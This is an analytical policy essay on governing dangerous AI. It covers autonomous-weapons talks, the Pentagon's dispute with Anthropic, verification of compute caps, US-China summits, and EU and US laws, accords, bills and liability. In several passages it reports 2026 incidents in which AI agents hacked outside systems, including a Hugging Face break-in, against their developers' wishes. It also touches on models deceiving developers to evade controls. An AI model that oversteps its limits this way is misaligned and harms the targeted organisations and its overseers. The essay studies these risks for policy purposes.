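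On 21 November 2026 in Geneva, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reached a compromise on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The members decide by consensus, and according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented them from starting negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons.

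Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which they wanted to negotiate within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Members instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

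The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but any major military power can still block what they write. The 98 states could negotiate a treaty of their own, as other countries did with landmines, but it would not bind the militaries that stayed out.

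### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished a company for limiting military use of its AI. Anthropic let national security agencies use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or what its contracts called "lethal autonomous warfare". In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared its products a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered their removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

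The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and weights, and might make the software stop working when soldiers needed it. It cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It also says AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

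Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. In August a judge in California threw out one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

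Anthropic restricted some uses of its model that it considered dangerous, and the Pentagon saw the restrictions themselves as a danger. The Pentagon has a point, because soldiers need tools that work, and many people would object to a private company deciding which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. But the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

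Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That gives other companies a strong incentive not to copy its limits, which works against the race to the top that Amodei hopes for. A developer that refuses to supply a military use cannot stop a government from buying from someone else, so limits on military AI will have to come mostly from governments.

### How a rival could check

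If the United States and China agreed to a compute cap, each would need to know how large a secret project it could detect. An H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A project with 1,000 of them would need about as much power as a large hospital and would take just over three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what the largest models of 2025 used. With 10,000 chips, it would need 14 megawatts and take about four months. With 100,000, it would need as much power as 100,000 American homes and take 12 days.

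No single method would find all of these projects, so inspectors would combine several. The sizes in the table are rough judgements based on those figures and on past cases.

| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records and tracking | In use with large gaps; location checks are new | Tens of thousands of smuggled chips, or chips a state makes for itself |
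| Satellite images and power data | In use | About 10,000 chips or fewer in an ordinary-looking building |
| Inspections | Routine for nuclear material, but not yet for AI between rival states | A project of any size at an unknown site |
| On-chip mechanisms | Basic security features on sale; versions for treaties are prototypes | Any number of chips without the mechanism |
| Interviews with staff | Used by weapons inspectors, but not in an AI agreement | A team of a few dozen whom inspectors don't know about |
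| Whistleblowers | Exist, but nobody can rely on them | A small, loyal team, or a large one in a closed society |
| Intelligence | In use | Perhaps 1,000 chips, or a better training method |

Lamberth and Scharre note that chip tracking can work even if it misses some chips, because a cheat needs a large number of them to train a frontier model. But the alleged Super Micro operation was big enough to supply about 80,000 H100s, which is far too many to miss. Records from the few factories that make advanced chips might be more reliable than records from resellers. Nvidia has also developed optional software that can report where its chips are.

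It is easier to find a building by satellite than to work out its purpose. In 2005 American analysts noticed an odd structure in the Syrian desert, but they identified it as a nuclear reactor only in 2007, with the help of photographs from inside. Data centres are easier to spot because they give off a lot of heat and need large power lines, and Epoch AI already estimates the size of the biggest ones from satellite images and public permits. But an image cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions.

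Inspectors could find out more on site, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could change its software after they left. Devices that monitored the software continuously would solve this, but they need further development and could raise false alarms. If a military updated its software for innocent reasons just before a conflict, its rivals might conclude that it was cheating. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms. If inspectors monitored 1,000 sites, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, they would have to resolve about ten mistaken accusations a year.

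Chips could do some of this checking. An H100 can already produce a signed report about its own security settings, which lets a customer confirm that a cloud company has set it up properly. A treaty would need chips that report how much training they have done without revealing the model, and whose reports stay accurate even after years in the hands of a government trying to falsify them. The second requirement is much harder to meet because the feature sold today mainly protects customers from outsiders and from the companies that rent them chips.

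Whistleblowers can reveal secret projects that technical monitoring misses. If each of 300 staff on a project had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 78%. With 30 staff, it would be only 14%. Both figures are probably too high for an authoritarian state, since the Soviet germ programme went on for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. Whistleblowers would therefore be more likely to expose a democracy's secret project than an authoritarian rival's, which is one reason an agreement would also need interviews and technical checks.

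Several weak methods of detecting secret projects can work well together. If five independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a project in a year, the combined chance would be 83%. But over the four months that a project with 10,000 chips would take, the combined chance would be only 45%. The methods also aren't fully independent, because a project that nobody has located escapes both inspections and interviews.

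A combination of these methods could probably find a secret project as large as today's frontier data centres, but it would not reliably find one with 1,000 chips. That gap is tolerable while 1,000 chips need three years to train a dangerous model. If better training methods cut the compute needed tenfold in a year, the same chips could train one in about four months. None of these detection methods would reliably find a few chips running an already trained model.

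### Announcements and limits

Verification only helps governments that want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can work out how to enforce it. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles despite their opposing aims, and an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. This weakens Trachtenberg's (2025) argument in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia are not open to a deal because they want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. A better reason for caution is that such agreements can break down. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a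 nuclear treaty with the United States, a year after invading Ukraine.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in Washington in September 2026 is useful, but it sets no limits on AI. If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The American trade representative said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

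Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The new American licensing rule for chips took effect the same day, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish basic safeguards and discussed superintelligence, which Trump did not define.

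The nearest thing to a limit came the next day, when Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country can see inside the other's command systems, and Lamberth and Scharre had warned that a rival probably couldn't tell whether a limit on AI was being followed, even in nuclear command. Human involvement is also a vague requirement, since it might mean choosing each target or approving a thousand at once.

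On November 3rd, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

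The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that influential people in Beijing take the danger seriously. Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms suggests that restraint requires such concern. But the essay doesn't show what China would give up. New laws could bind Chinese companies, but other governments could not easily check how strictly officials enforced those laws or whether they applied to the military. Xi also risks little by calling for cooperation while Trump rejects global rules.

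On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office. Disclosure and independent checks could become real verification if governments said what developers had to disclose and who could check it. So far the proposal sets no limit on training or use. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so Britain may have to choose between a weak text that they all sign and a stronger one without some of them.

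The Soviet germ programme suggests that an informal promise may be worth more than a binding treaty if rivals can check only the promise. Governments would therefore show that they are really willing to accept limits by what they let each other see and what they give up.

A modest first sign that two rival states might accept checks would be a joint test of verification equipment at an ordinary data centre with no secrets in it. It would be a stronger sign if each state declared its ten largest data centres and let the other choose one and count its chips. Governments could also announce training runs above a certain size in advance, which satellites and power records could partly confirm. Keeping to these arrangements through a serious dispute over Taiwan or chip exports would be better evidence of commitment than signing them at a friendly summit.

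The most convincing sign that states will accept limits that can be checked would be a limit on something their own armed forces want, and one that covers military data centres. A government that exempted its military could move a banned project there without breaking the agreement. Nothing the United States and China announced in September or November includes such a limit.

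## What governments can do if prevention is partial

Until rival states agree on limits they can verify, each government has to rely mainly on its power over the companies and people within its reach. Rules that make a large company test its models do nothing about someone who modifies a downloaded model, so different paths to dangerous AI need different rules.

| Path | Who is responsible | Rules that reach them | What the rules leave uncovered |
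|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The developer | Risk assessments, incident reports and audits under EU and American state laws | Small or secret projects, and perhaps a large company's internal research |
| Flawed data | The developer and its data suppliers | The same laws, plus an EU duty to publish a summary of the training data | Anonymous authors of poisoned web pages, and bad data that passes screening |
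| Tampering | Thieves, insiders and people who alter open-weight models | Laws on hacking and trade secrets, and security duties for large developers | Changes to a model that someone downloaded lawfully |
| Misuse | The user | Laws on hacking, weapons and terrorism, and regulators of banks and other industries | Attackers abroad, and people whom punishment doesn't deter |
| Military use | Armed forces and their suppliers | The laws of war and government contracts | Most choices about design and testing |

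Governments have the most control over accidents at large companies, which have offices, assets and customers to lose, and the least over people who alter open-weight models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on its developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

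Rules for users can help when no regulator can reach the developer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises American national banks, has given its examiners a framework for checking how banks use AI. It covers human supervision, testing, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. A bank that ran a foreign open-weight model would still have to satisfy its examiner, even if the developer had never dealt with an American official. This supervision would not cover criminals using the same model.

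### Several imperfect layers

No single rule will stop every attempt, so governments usually combine several. Suppose three layers of protection each stop 80% of attempts to cause harm. If they fail independently, the share that gets through all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If three layers of defense each miss 20% of attempts and fail independently, 8 attempts in 1,000 get through. But if all three miss the same attempts, 200 in 1,000 get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

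The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled enough to defeat every layer, and each layer stops eight ninths of attempts by everyone else. Each layer then stops 80% of attempts overall, but about 10.1% get through all three. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce this only to 10.0%. A government in that position would do better to find out which weaknesses its layers share than to add another layer.

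Protections against dangerous AI often share a weakness. Refusals, customer checks and account bans all stop working when an attacker downloads a model instead of using a hosted one. If a company uses similar AI models to do the work, monitor it and investigate what went wrong, those models may share the same flaws. Protections would be more reliable if they acted at different points. To stop an engineered pathogen, for example, an AI company could refuse dangerous requests, a DNA supplier could screen orders, and a health agency could watch for unusual infections.

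Layered defenses work best when each successful attack does limited harm. If 100 groups each made one independent attempt with a 0.8% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is 55%. That risk may be acceptable for data theft, but not for an attack that could kill millions.

### Laws that bind developers

The strongest law now in force is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). American obligations come mostly from state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the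 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the one in Illinois.

| Law | Main duties | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure their models | Systems used only for military or national security purposes, models built only for research, and developers that stay out of the European market |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days | Developers whose models used 10²⁶ FLOP or less; those with revenue of $500 million or less need not publish a framework |
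| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Developers too small to count as large |

The state laws cannot bind the American armed forces, and none of the four laws would find a secret project by itself. Whistleblower protection is the part most likely to expose one. The laws can apply to foreign companies that do business in these places, but a regulator has little power over a developer that posts its model weights online and has no local customers or assets.

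The size thresholds will also become less useful as training methods improve. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each used about half that or less. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will drop below the EU threshold in about two years, or in one year if the compute falls tenfold. The Commission can partly address this by designating smaller models individually, but it has to identify them first.

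For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or about ten minutes of that company's revenue. The state laws will therefore depend more on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid stricter rules than on fines.

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents exposed another gap. As California's legislature passed it, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue it had nothing to report. A better definition would include near misses.

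The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the break-ins as soon as December, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers the companies' tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the strongest AI law in force does not apply to the most serious AI accidents so far. Their argument is stronger for OpenAI's internal research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The Commission could reply that the act requires developers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of their most capable models, as well as from their sale or use.

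### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied mainly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). The chief executives of Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic signed it, as did OpenAI's president.

Under the voluntary White House AI safety accord, frontier developers should have internal controls that track dangerous abilities, check alignment and block cyberattacks (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A dedicated team should run these controls, and an outside auditor should verify that they work. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems the auditor finds.

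Several of the signatories already did some of this. The auditor and the board committee are probably the most valuable parts, because an internal team can warn executives but can't make them listen. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent committee might have taken those warnings more seriously if it had been told about them.

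*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation has advantages, since the companies know their systems better than officials do and can change a standard faster than Congress can. But the signatories will meet to write the standards by which auditors judge them,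 and any of them can leave. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause shows how easily a company can abandon a voluntary commitment.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This deadline will be the accord's first test. If every company meets it and lets its auditor publish unwelcome findings, the accord will have achieved, a year sooner, what only Illinois has so far written into state law.

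The accord could also gain some legal weight indirectly. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance for prosecutors assessing compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), officials emphasised control of AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. So a company that ignored the accord might do worse in a criminal case, but only if it was suspected of breaking a law.

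### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has drafted many bills on frontier AI but has not passed any into law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of these proposals had a date for a vote.

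Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three proposals that stood out by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

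The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

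The SAFE AI Act is best suited to preventing accidents like those of 2026, because its evaluators would be present while a company trained and tested a model. A licence that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones in ten months or less, so by then anyone might be able to download a model as capable as today's best. The MONITOR Act's licences would help more against misuse of new models, provided the government could also deal with foreign developers who publish weights without seeking a licence.

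Another important difference is who bears the burden of proof. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

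The burden of proof matters when tests are imperfect. Suppose one new model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has only a 15% chance of being dangerous. A court that required proof that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would let it through, while a licensing agency could hold it back for more tests. The agency would catch most of the dangerous models, but about 85% of the models it delayed would be safe. Licensing is worth those delays if a mistaken release could be catastrophic and better tests take weeks, but much less so if a political appointee can delay a safe model for years.

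### Should building malevolent AI be a crime?

No country appears to have taken the step Yampolskiy considers necessary, a general law against creating malevolent AI, though some laws come close.

Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Violations carry civil fines of up to $200,000 each in most cases. The ban does not cover systems that do the harm themselves. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to criminalise making, possessing or supplying AI models designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. The bill is a useful precedent because making or having such a model would be a crime even if nobody had used it.

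Older laws cover many of the worst cases. In the United States, developing a biological weapon can lead to life imprisonment, and in Britain it is a crime to make a tool intended for hacking. Someone who trained an AI system as part of a plan for such an attack could often be prosecuted before carrying it out. Those who fall outside these laws are mostly people with no particular attack in mind, such as someone who wants to release a destructive AI and see what happens, and people who remove safeguards without caring how others will use the result.

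A new law would have to define the crime carefully. If prosecutors had to prove intent to cause mass harm, the law would cover few people whom existing laws don't already cover. If recklessness were enough, it might also apply to frontier companies, which many of their critics consider reckless. It could also apply to safety researchers who build misaligned models to study them, as Betley's team did with GPT-4o. The law could exempt registered research on small, isolated models, but malicious researchers would then have a reason to register.

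Such a law would not deter a foreign military or the few people who want to cause a catastrophe, but it could deter others whose help they need. An engineer might refuse to join a project, a cloud company might close the project's account, and the police could act before any harm was done. The law would have less effect on a doomsday cult with its own scientists and laboratories, like Aum Shinrikyo, than on one that had to hire specialists.

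Criminal law should deter the builders of superintelligence much better, because they are wealthy, well known and open about what they are doing. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence, told Canadian legislators that companies advertise superintelligence as their goal, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said that publicly acknowledging the danger would be a first step towards stigmatising and perhaps outlawing it. A chief executive who risked prison would probably stop, or move to a country without such a law.

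Criminal law is harder to apply when an AI agent does something that nobody ordered. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and if an agent hacks a company against its developer's wishes, there may be no person who had one. *Law-Following AI* warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and argues that developers should design agents to obey the law. This would help against users who give criminal orders, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that it would not guarantee obedience.

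Civil liability can apply without proof of intent. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some harms, meaning that a company would have to pay even if it had been careful, and compulsory insurance for some uses. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect their customers' precautions. But no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% yearly risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. Liability therefore works well for moderate accidents but poorly for catastrophes, and it is almost useless against a criminal with no assets.

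### Choosing without knowing whether prevention will work

Governments have to choose policies before they know whether prevention will last, only delay dangerous AI, or fail. If it can last, they should put most of their effort into licences, inspections and treaties, and accept that some of these will be permanent. If it can only delay dangerous AI, each restriction should gain time for something specific, such as fixing software flaws or learning to align the next model. Once a dangerous model is already widely available, restricting similar ones mostly inconveniences honest users, and the money spent on enforcement would do more good in hospitals, power grids and vaccine factories.

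The right balance also depends on the danger. Let *q* be the chance that prevention works, *r* the share of the harm that preparation would avoid if prevention failed, and *H* the harm without any preparation. The expected harm is

(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*H*

Raising *q*, the probability that prevention succeeds, by ten percentage points reduces expected harm by 0.1 × (1 − *r*)*H*, where *H* is the damage if prevention fails and there are no defences, and *r* is the share of that damage defences avoid. If good defences could avoid 80% of the damage from hacking, the ten-point increase would reduce expected harm by only 2% of *H*. If defences could avoid just 5% of the damage from a misaligned superintelligence, the same increase would reduce expected harm by 9.5% of *H*, and *H* would be vastly larger. So a government could sensibly give up on keeping hacking tools away from criminals while trying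 very hard to prevent superintelligence.

Some measures are worthwhile in all three cases. Incident reports would help regulators enforce lasting limits, show defenders what to fix during a delay, and help victims respond if prevention failed. They would also help governments work out which case they are in. Technically trained officials, whistleblower protection and better security for model weights are also worthwhile in every case.

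Heavy penalties for accidents encourage care but also give companies a reason to hide mistakes. American aviation regulators reduced this problem by waiving penalties for many kinds of unintentional violation when pilots report them promptly. AI regulators could do the same for near misses while still punishing concealment. A company that has caused serious harm should not escape liability by reporting it.

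Limiting access to the best models keeps them from attackers but also from many defenders. Concentrating AI in a few companies makes it easier to inspect but gives those companies more power and makes a theft or mistake at any one of them more serious. American export controls may lengthen America's lead in AI, but they also make China less willing to accept the inspections that a lasting agreement would need.

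When the evidence is unclear, governments should usually avoid decisions they can't reverse, such as allowing a developer to publish a model's weights. Suppose waiting six months would cost users $1 billion in lost benefits and give researchers a 2% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 billion of damage. Waiting would be worth it because it would prevent an expected $2 billion of damage. But it would prevent almost none if similar models were already available and would cause the same damage anyway.
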